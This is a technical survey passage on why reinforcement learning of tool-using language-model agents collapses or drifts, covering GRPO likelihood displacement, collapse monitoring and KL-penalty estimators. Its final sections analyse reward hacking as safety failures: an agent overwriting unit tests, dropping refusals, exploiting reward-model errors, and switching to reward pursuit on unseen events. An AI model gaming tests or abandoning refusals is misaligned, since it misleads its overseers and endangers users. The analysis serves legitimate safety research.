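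A correct response can lose probability because failed rollouts often contain nearly the same text. In one example, two rollouts searched for the winner of Australia's 2015 National Rugby League final and found much the same evidence. One correctly answered "North Queensland Cowboys", but the other answered "North Queensland", which was wrong. GRPO penalised every token of the second rollout, including its search, which was good. By update 140, about 60 percent of incorrect responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct one.

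Improbable tokens make training more unstable. When an update penalises a token with probability $p$, it pushes down that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.1 is therefore pushed down nine times as hard as one with a probability of 0.9. As the model becomes less confident, failed rollouts contain more improbable tokens, which produce larger penalties and lower its confidence further. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. They also found that responses became less likely with each additional round of tool use.

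Researchers directly measured how a single GRPO update on one question changed the likelihood of that question's correct responses, restoring the weights before testing the next question. Between updates 120 and 140 of training, the likelihood fell for more than half of the questions tested.

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a response that should be preserved becomes less likely. It covers responses with an advantage of zero or more. For each token $k$ in one turn of the model's output, let $d_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_k)$, which is positive if the token has become less likely. The penalty for that turn is

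$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k d_k > 0\Big]\sum_k \max(0, d_k)$$

The first factor is 1 if the turn as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise. If the log-probabilities of a turn's three tokens change by +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, the turn has become more likely, so there is no penalty. If they change by +0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, the penalty is 0.3. The trainer averages the penalties over all tokens and multiplies the result by a weight, usually 0.2.

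The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO figures come from the Search-R1 paper and describe the best checkpoint before collapse. The smaller base model made only one search per question with either method. A variant that weakened the penalty on final-answer tokens raised this to more than two and raised accuracy to 44.0 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent over the 31.2 percent in the table. The paper's headline gain of 45.2 percent matches a lower baseline of 30.3 percent, from a model trained on only one of the two datasets.

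On the instruction-tuned 3B model, ordinary GRPO collapsed at about update 200. Adding the LLDS penalty with a weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about update 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. This supports the idea that falling likelihood helps cause the collapse. But LLDS compares the model with a recent version of itself, not with its supervised checkpoint, so the agent can still drift far from that checkpoint through changes that keep successful responses likely.

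### RAGEN and what later work changed

In *RAGEN*, an influential earlier account of multi-turn instability, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on three simple tasks: choosing between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player may slip. With both PPO and GRPO, performance on the gambling task and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model on WebShop, and that training remained stable.

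On the gambling task, the model's reasoning was varied at first but later repeated stock phrases, a pattern the study calls the Echo Trap. The spread of rewards among rollouts often shrank before performance fell. With PPO on FrozenLake, the spread dropped at update 40, and average reward collapsed at update 90. Gradient spikes came later and usually marked a collapse from which training did not recover.

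The remedy was to train only on the questions with the widest spread of rewards. In the FrozenLake runs with PPO, keeping three-quarters of the data delayed collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping half prevented it. But the gambling task has only one turn, so errors compounding over turns cannot have caused its collapse.

Later work changed this account in three ways. First, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy, which *RAGEN* treats as an early warning, can miss a failure in which reasoning stays varied for each question but becomes much the same across questions. *RAGEN-2* tested for this failure by checking whether the model gave each piece of reasoning a higher likelihood under its own question than under the others in the batch. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this measure fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across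 runs, the best measure of this kind correlated only modestly with success, at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

Entropy can move in either direction before a collapse. It rose in Deng and colleagues' search agents, and *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) also reports that rising entropy accompanied collapse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies agents rewarded for predictions, reports that entropy fell before collapse but also fell in three healthy runs. A signal that combined falling entropy with saturated predictions and a fixed response length appeared 15 to 30 updates before the collapse.

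The second change is to the filter, which in *RAGEN* kept a fixed share of questions, by default a quarter. *RAGEN-2* keeps enough questions to cover a chosen share of the total variance in reward. With PPO, this raised the 3B model's average peak success on four tasks from 67.6 to 74.5 percent. The advantage disappeared in FrozenLake when movement became almost entirely random, because differences in reward then reflected luck.

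The third change is to look more closely at the tool calls. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model directly by reinforcement learning on 300 tool-use tasks. Fragments of tool-call markup began to appear in its ordinary replies, and later most outputs opened a tool call and ended immediately. Supervised training on other tool-use examples beforehand prevented this collapse, although a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sometimes collapsed even after such training.

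In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics with a code tool kept calling it at a steady rate, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. Part of the paper's explanation is that models tend to try again after a failed call, so rollouts that end in a wrong answer often contain more tool-call text.

Suppose three correct rollouts have two turns each, with 40 tool-call tokens per turn, and one incorrect rollout has four turns, with 60 per turn. The version of GRPO in that study counts each rollout once per turn when it calculates the mean and standard deviation, so the advantages are about +0.816 for the correct rollouts and −1.225 for the incorrect one. The three correct rollouts contain 240 tool-call tokens in total, as does the incorrect one, so the advantages summed over these tokens come to $240 \times (0.816 - 1.225)$, or about −98.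 Training therefore discourages the sampled tool calls overall, even though three of the four rollouts succeeded.

### A worked monitoring table

The table shows invented readings from a run whose average reward has risen from 0.45 to 0.55 after 80 updates.

| Signal | Start | Update 80 | What the readings suggest | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio tail after tool outputs (95th percentile of absolute log-ratio) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Updates are becoming unstable after tool outputs | A habit that fades through many small updates |
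| Log-likelihood of correct responses, per token | −0.30 | −0.45 | Lazy Likelihood Displacement may have begun | An agent growing more confident in answers without tools |
| Entropy, per token | 0.35 | 0.55 | The model's choices are becoming more random | Varied reasoning that ignores the question |
| Tool initiation rate | 70% | 69% | The agent has kept the habit of calling tools | Malformed, failed or useless calls |
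| Share of calls that run successfully | 90% | 72% | The quality of the calls is falling | Valid calls that do not help |
| Accuracy with tools / without tools | 48% / 40% | 54% / 53% | Tools add 1 point, down from 8 | Changes in conduct that do not affect correctness |

Reward and the tool initiation rate look healthy here, but the other signals are reason to stop and read some rollouts. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the tool initiation rate collapsed while accuracy rose.

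Likelihood and entropy overlap more than they appear to in the table. The log-likelihood per token, averaged over all fresh rollouts, is the negative of the entropy. Likelihood adds information only if the developer calculates it for correct responses alone or on a fixed set of stored responses.

Developers have to set warning levels from their own earlier runs, since none of these studies establishes a threshold that holds across models and tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents that take more than 75 tool-using turns, describes a training procedure that detects a collapse only when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. The procedure then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. That rule would not detect the problem in the invented run, where entropy and reward are both rising. A sustained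 fall in the likelihood of correct responses would be a better trigger there, and a stronger entropy bonus would probably be the wrong response.

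## How does a KL penalty hold an agent near its starting point?

A KL penalty makes the policy pay for moving away from a reference policy. For a single task, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has moved 2 nats from the reference must earn 0.2 more reward to break even.

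The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves the form that Chen and colleagues use:

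$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy produces one behaviour with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. At $\beta = 0.5$, the second behaviour's weight is $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.739$ and the first keeps its weight of 0.9, so the second's probability rises to $0.739/1.639 = 0.45$ and the first remains more likely. Reducing $\beta$ fivefold to 0.1 raises the second behaviour's weight to $0.1 \times e^{10}$, about 2,203, and its probability to more than 99.9 percent.

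GRPO complicates the choice of $\beta$ because it divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. In the first section's group, with two successes in eight, the standard deviation is 0.433, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same effect as a $\beta$ of 0.043 would with the undivided reward.

### A brake on selection

Under the selection equation, each rollout's probability after training time $t$ is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{Rt}$, where $R$ is its reward. In the penalised optimum $\pi^*$, that factor is $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the same idealised assumptions, a KL penalty therefore stops selection at time $t = 1/\beta$.

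In the earlier example, half of the rollouts called a tool, and accuracy was 30 percent with tools and 60 percent without. A penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ stops the process at $t = 2$, where tool use has fallen to 37.6 percent and overall accuracy has risen to 85.8 percent. Holding tool use at 45 percent would take a $\beta$ of about 1.5, but overall accuracy would then stop at about 61 percent, because the penalty can't slow the loss of tool use without slowing everything else the agent learns from the reward.

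Many recent recipes use $\beta = 0.0001$, which corresponds to $t = 10{,}000$. By then selection is complete, so a penalty this small cannot protect behaviour that lowers reward. It can still affect the choice between policies that earn the same reward. Without a penalty, a policy that repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that uses a hundred. With any positive $\beta$, the optimum keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as in the reference policy, which preserves variety.

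### Three ways to estimate the divergence

A trainer cannot sum over every possible rollout, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens the policy sampled. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t)$ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's. Practitioners use three estimators, called k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to the agent from the first section, whose reference policy calls a tool half the time and whose current policy does so 5 percent of the time. The true divergence is 0.49 nats.

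| Estimator | Formula | Value if the agent answers directly (95%) | Value if it calls a tool (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\ln u$ | 0.64 | −2.30 | 0.49 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2$ | 0.21 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| k3 | $u - 1 - \ln u$ | 0.17 | 6.70 | 0.49 |

Both k1 and k3 give the right average. Many trainers prefer k3 because it is never negative and varies less between samples when the two policies are close. In this example the policies are far apart, and k3 varies more than k1.

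However, training depends on the gradient of the estimate, which depends on where the estimate enters the calculation. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, traditionally used PPO with a penalty subtracted from the reward at each token. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, a difference that both Lambert and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) point out. When the penalty is in the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that raises or lowers the reward for each sampled token, but the software differentiates the estimate when it is in the loss.

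Tang and Munos (2025) analysed the second case in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without holding the agent near its starting point. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the reference policy first.

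Placing k3 in the reward causes a different error. In the table, a tool call gets a penalty of 6.70 and a direct answer gets 0.17, so training discourages tool calls, which have already become too rare. With k1 in the reward, the tool call's penalty is −2.30, which is a bonus, and the policy moves back towards the reference.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, without tools, at four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

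| Estimator and position | Gradient of the intended penalty? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No, zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | No, opposite direction of KL | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative gain in accuracy for Qwen was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on university science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy in both versions.

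### The standard implementation and abandoned habits

Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show which version better preserves a habit. As the first section explained, KL(current ‖ starting) penalises the current policy only mildly for dropping a behaviour the starting policy had, while KL(starting ‖ current) penalises this heavily. The usual GRPO implementation accidentally applies the second kind of pressure because it differentiates k3.

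The next table shows how strongly each version pushes the tool call's score (the number the model converts into a probability) back up. The reference still calls a tool half the time, and the figures have not yet been multiplied by $\beta$.

| Current probability of a tool call | Intended penalty, average push | k3 in the loss, average push | k3 in the loss, push from one sampled tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
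| 25% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.50 | 499 |

The intended penalty almost vanishes as the habit dies out, but the accidental one grows stronger. The accidental penalty also changes where training ends up. Tang and Munos give the optimum under it as $\pi(y) = \beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the unrewarded behaviour would keep 8.9 percent of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 0.04 percent under the intended penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$, it would keep 41 percent, compared with 55 percent under the intended penalty.

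This protection is unreliable, as the last column shows. At a probability of 0.1 percent, most small batches contain no tool call and so produce almost no push, while a batch with a single call produces an enormous one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open model, describes the same problem. When a sampled token is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, k3 gives it an unbounded weight, and the resulting noise makes training unstable.

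DeepSeek's remedy is to multiply k3 by the importance ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,(u - 1 - \ln u)$$

On fresh rollouts this ratio equals 1, so the value of the estimate does not change. But the ratio has its own gradient, which cancels the $u - 1$ part and leaves a weight of $-\ln u$. The push from one sampled tool call with a probability of 0.1 percent drops from 499 to about 6. The correction also restores the intended direction of the penalty, so by the same arithmetic it should do less to revive a habit that has nearly disappeared. None of these studies tested this prediction on an agent's tool use.

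Other work reaches similar gradients in different ways. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an estimator called k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. The paper also warns that k2's gradient becomes biased when the rollouts come from an older policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for models that generate text by progressively filling in a whole passage. There the ratio covers a whole response, and k3's exponential term grows quickly. A log-ratio of 12 gives a k3 value of about 163,000 and a k2 value of 72.

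### Tool outputs and long rollouts

In a tool-using agent, the trainer should compute the penalty only on tokens the model wrote. All three estimators assume that the current policy sampled the token, but tool output comes from an interpreter or search engine. Including that text would penalise the model for changing how it predicts tool output, which is not part of its behaviour. If the penalty is part of the reward, the agent could also gain or lose reward depending on what a website returned.

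Masking does not determine whether later divergence should count against an earlier decision that led to it. A tool call brings new text into the context, and the policy may then depart further from the reference. A loss that sums separate token-level penalties ignores this effect, so it captures only part of the gradient of the divergence over a whole rollout, as Tang and Munos show. DeepSeek's correction also works at the token level.

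A penalty in the reward can include the later divergence, but it may discourage tool use. Suppose rollouts with tools accumulate 30 nats of divergence and direct answers accumulate 10. At $\beta = 0.01$, rollouts with tools lose 0.3 of reward and direct answers lose 0.1, which adds an incentive to answer directly. If tool use falls under such a penalty, developers should compare the average penalty of the two groups before attributing the drop to the task reward.

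### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) traces the penalty's use in RLHF to a 2020 summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. That model was trained on responses from the initial policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that starting point. The penalty kept the policy where the scores were still accurate, which limited reward hacking, though only up to a point, as the next section discusses.

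This reason is much weaker when a program checks the answer against a known solution, because the check is as accurate for a distant policy as for a nearby one. The penalty also slows learning, and the trainer must keep a second copy of the model in memory and run it on every rollout. In 2025 two influential recipes, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, trained reasoning models without the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument in DAPO and similar work that a model learning long chains of reasoning naturally diverges from its starting point, so there is little sense in holding it there. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that DAPO and Dr. GRPO could drop the penalty because they had plenty of fresh data.

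Developers of large models differ on whether to use the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the reported training recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 omit it, while Kimi K2's includes it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. Some tool-use recipes have followed the reasoning models in dropping the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), for example, includes the KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

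### ProRL and resetting the reference

NVIDIA argued for keeping a small penalty in its work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which *Scaling Up RL* describes. NVIDIA started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's examples. It then trained the model on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, with $\beta = 0.0001$ and the k3 estimator.

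NVIDIA replies that the critics' argument mostly concerns base models without supervised training, and that a model that already produces coherent reasoning is worth staying close to. In a comparison of training runs, entropy fell sharply and stayed low under GRPO without a KL penalty, and a penalty of 0.0001 slowed the fall. A looser upper clipping limit, taken from DAPO, and an entropy bonus that switched on when needed also helped. The final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's methods, so its results do not show what the penalty contributed alone.

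In a long run, the policy moves further from the fixed reference as it improves, and the penalty comes to dominate the loss and shrinks the useful updates. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores stalled or fell, and also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores rose again. This is the clearest evidence NVIDIA gives for resets, because around later ones it also changed the data, the reward or the number of rollouts. However, it does not separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimiser.

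*DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar practice, periodically updating the reference during runs of thousands of steps. Ackermann and colleagues offer a different explanation for why it works. In their summarisation experiments, resets led training to regions where small changes to the policy changed the reward less and where the reward model was more accurate.

A reset also removes the supervised anchor. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round multiplies the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $k$ rounds the policy is

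$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round with the weaker penalty $\beta/k$ would give. In the two-behaviour example with $\beta = 0.5$, the rewarded behaviour rises from 10 percent to 45 percent in the first round, 86 percent in the second and 98 percent in the third. Five rounds have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

Resetting the reference can also make the penalty discourage the original behaviour. Suppose an agent called tools on 70 percent of questions after supervised training and now calls them on 20 percent. Its decision whether to call a tool has diverged from the supervised checkpoint by 0.53 nats, and the penalty pushes tool use back up. After a reset, the divergence is zero, and returning to 70 percent would raise it to 0.58 nats. A developer who resets the reference should therefore also keep the supervised checkpoint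 and continue to measure the agent's behaviour and divergence against it.

### CANOPY: an agent with few tasks

Pu and colleagues, whose training method is called CANOPY, ran the most direct test of the penalty on a tool-using agent. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python to complete everyday tasks in nine simulated applications. Unit tests check whether the applications ended up in the right state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

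AppWorld has only 90 training tasks. Each of the 90 training steps used all of them, with 32 rollouts per task. An average rollout had about 42 turns and 11,000 tokens. The KL penalty used the k3 estimator in the loss, with $\beta = 0.0001$, and applied only to the agent's own tokens. The trainer made one update per batch, so the importance ratio was always exactly 1.

The large groups were meant to provide a learning signal on hard tasks, since a larger group is more likely to contain both successes and failures. If the agent solves a task 5 percent of the time, the chance of getting both is 34 percent with 8 rollouts and 81 percent with 32.

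The trained agent completed an average of 79.5 percent of the 168 tasks in the standard test set over four attempts, compared with 22.8 percent for the untrained model. With more turns and a longer context at test time, it averaged 83.2 percent, and a single leaderboard attempt reached 86.9 percent. Pu and colleagues then retrained the model six times, changing one element of the method each time. The table gives test scores with the original limits on turns and context.

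| Change | Tasks completed (%) | Entropy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1 | 0.140 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| 8 rollouts per task | 63.1 | 0.156 |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1 | 0.036 |

Removing the penalty lowered performance by 7.0 points. The runs with and without the penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without the penalty, and its score on the development tasks levelled off at 81.6 percent, while the other run reached 87.3 percent. Its gradient norm at the last step was 47,000, compared with 0.014 in the full version, so the optimisation had become unstable. Its average training reward was still 0.984, so monitoring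 the reward would not have revealed the problem.

By that stage the agent solved nearly all of its training tasks. If it solved every task 99 percent of the time, about 72 percent of groups of 32 attempts would contain no failures, so their advantages would all be zero. The penalty still produces a gradient on those groups, which may be why such a small coefficient had a visible effect. Pu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the idea that a weak penalty determines which of several equally rewarded policies the agent learns.

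Making two updates from each batch lowered performance by 17.4 points, more than any other change. The trainer updated the model on one half of each batch and then the other, so the second update used rollouts from a slightly older policy. Because this also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, Pu and colleagues say they cannot attribute the loss to stale data alone. Clipping affected fewer than 0.3 percent of tokens, so a conventional chart of clipping would not have shown a problem. This version kept the KL penalty, yet its entropy fell as far as it did without one. A coefficient of 0.0001 was evidently too small to prevent collapse when the updates changed in this way.

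Each row of the table comes from one training run. Pu and colleagues estimate that randomness in testing produces an error of about half a point, but they did not measure variation between training runs. The 7-point loss, which came with a matching collapse in entropy, is hard to dismiss, but its exact size could easily change with another seed. The reliability of the simulated applications also affected the results, as similar runs had levelled off near 47 percent before the team repaired faults in that software.

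CANOPY is also limited evidence about supervised habits. The reference was the starting Qwen model, which had received no supervised training on AppWorld. The agent had to write code to do anything, so the experiment could not show a decline in tool use, and Pu and colleagues did not measure refusals or admissions of failure. The penalty preserved variety in the agent's behaviour, but this does not show that it would preserve a particular way of behaving.

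### When the penalty pays

The case for a penalty is strongest in a long run on few tasks. Repetition exhausts the reward signal and leaves the policy free to narrow, as CANOPY showed over 90 visits to each task. The same team trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair software on 5,639 tasks, visiting each about three times and using a much larger penalty coefficient of 0.01. The share of problems solved rose from 31.3 to 47.9 percent, but the team reported no run without the penalty, so the result does not show whether the penalty was needed.

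A second reason to use a KL penalty is that it can stabilise training on delayed data. Large systems often generate rollouts with an older copy of the policy while the current one is training. Shah and colleagues tested this setup with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.005 stabilised it, using either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss.

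The penalty is less necessary when fresh tasks are plentiful, answers can be checked exactly and updates are made promptly. It may only slow learning, as in Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, where accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose. Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the penalty isn't essential for retaining unrelated skills in short runs.

A KL coefficient of 0.0001 may be enough to keep training stable, but it does almost nothing to preserve a supervised habit that lowers the reward. To preserve such a habit, a developer needs a reference model that still has it and a coefficient large enough to make the penalty comparable to the reward gained by dropping it. The developer also has to accept slower progress on the task.

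## When does a KL penalty fail to stop drift?

A KL penalty does little to stop a rare action from becoming routine. Suppose a coding agent's reference policy overwrites the unit tests in one rollout out of 1,000, and reinforcement learning makes the agent do so every time. The divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, for the whole rollout. At $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty subtracts only 0.007 from the reward, while passing the tests can add 1.

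The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity. The last column below assumes that the action raises the reward from 0 to 1, and uses the formula for the penalised optimum, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also derives.

| How often the reference takes the action | Cost of making it certain | Cost in reward at $\beta = 0.001$ | $\beta$ at which the optimum takes it half the time |
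|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 nats | 0.021 | 0.048 |

Keeping the probability of the one-in-1,000 action below 1 percent would require a $\beta$ of about 0.43. With that penalty, an honest agent that initially solves 10 percent of its tasks could not improve beyond 53 percent.

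The KL penalty can also be too small to stop an agent from dropping a good habit, as the first section showed with tool calls. If the reference shows the habit with probability $h$, dropping it entirely adds $-\ln(1-h)$ to the KL divergence. For an agent that refused 99 percent of harmful requests, never refusing would add 4.6 nats, which reduces the reward by only 0.005 at $\beta = 0.001$. A later section covers what happens to refusals in search agents.

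In practice, rare actions are less likely to cause drift mainly because training can reinforce only the actions it samples. A one-in-1,000 action would appear about four times in an update with 4,096 rollouts, while a one-in-a-million action would appear about once every 244 updates.

### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL divergence needed to reach a high reward can shrink towards zero when the reward has no upper limit. The measured reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the measurement error. The result requires the error to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

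The construction sets a high threshold $t$ and raises the share of responses with errors above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The table uses $c = 1$ and two invented error distributions. Errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed distribution and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses moved above it | Heavy tail: divergence | Heavy tail: rise in average reward | Light tail: divergence | Light tail: rise in average reward |
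|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 1.3 | 0.68 nats | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 1.5 | 0.94 nats | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 nats | 1.5 | 1.00 nats | 1.0 |

With the heavy tail, increasing $c$ lets the policy reach any given average reward with as little divergence as desired, by relying on rarer and more extreme errors. The true value $V$ need not improve. With a light tail, a limit on divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

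Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail without independence. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true value but is large only for mediocre responses, so selecting for very high measured reward picks out mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive.

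"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested for heavy-tailed scores in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random and model-written text mostly looked light-tailed. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out more extreme errors.

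The theorem does not apply directly to an agent whose reward is 0 or 1, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. It could apply to an agent rewarded with trading profit, an example from Kwa and colleagues. Clipping the profit would remove the heavy tail, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to avoid very large losses. For most tool-using agents, the problem shown by the arithmetic at the start of this section is more relevant, since it requires only that the wrong behaviour earn a reward of 1.

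### A reference that only imitates

A supervised checkpoint is an imperfect copy of its demonstrators, the people or models that wrote its examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to the checkpoint does not guarantee staying close to the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never delete a customer's records, but the checkpoint gives deletion a probability of 0.1 percent because its examples did not rule it out. A policy identical to the checkpoint then has zero KL divergence from the checkpoint but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators.

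The main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every program that could explain its examples and gives shorter ones more weight. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program that explains the demonstrators' behaviour, and pick an event that has never happened in the examples.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues reward. If this adds $\Delta$ bits to the length, the second program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
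3. The examples cannot separate the two programs, because they make the same predictions until the event happens. The ratio of their weights therefore stays the same however many examples the imitator sees.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator gives at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to pursuing reward. A policy that switches to this completely pays at most about $\Delta$ bits of divergence.

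The policy incurs that penalty once, however long it continues afterwards. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits (69 nats), the switch would reduce the reward by 0.07 at $\beta = 0.001$. More examples help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

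The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that GRPO would find one, and real language models only loosely resemble the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained an agent by reinforcement learning with a penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The base model tended to leave some probability on simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. The experiment does not test their further assumption that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe.

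A supervised agent often receives tool outputs unlike any in its examples, and in these situations its checkpoint is least informative about what the demonstrators would have done. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over actions a person might take. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method requires too much computation, and they could not test it.

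### Penalising the states an agent reaches

Another option is to replace KL with a different measure of distance, but some measures are worse. Cohen and colleagues give the example of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to any event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would let an agent do something disastrous in 1 percent of rollouts even if the reference policy never did it.

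In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose two changes. The first is to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, instead of their action probabilities. For a tool-using agent, the state would include files and databases, and two commands that differ by one token can affect these very differently.

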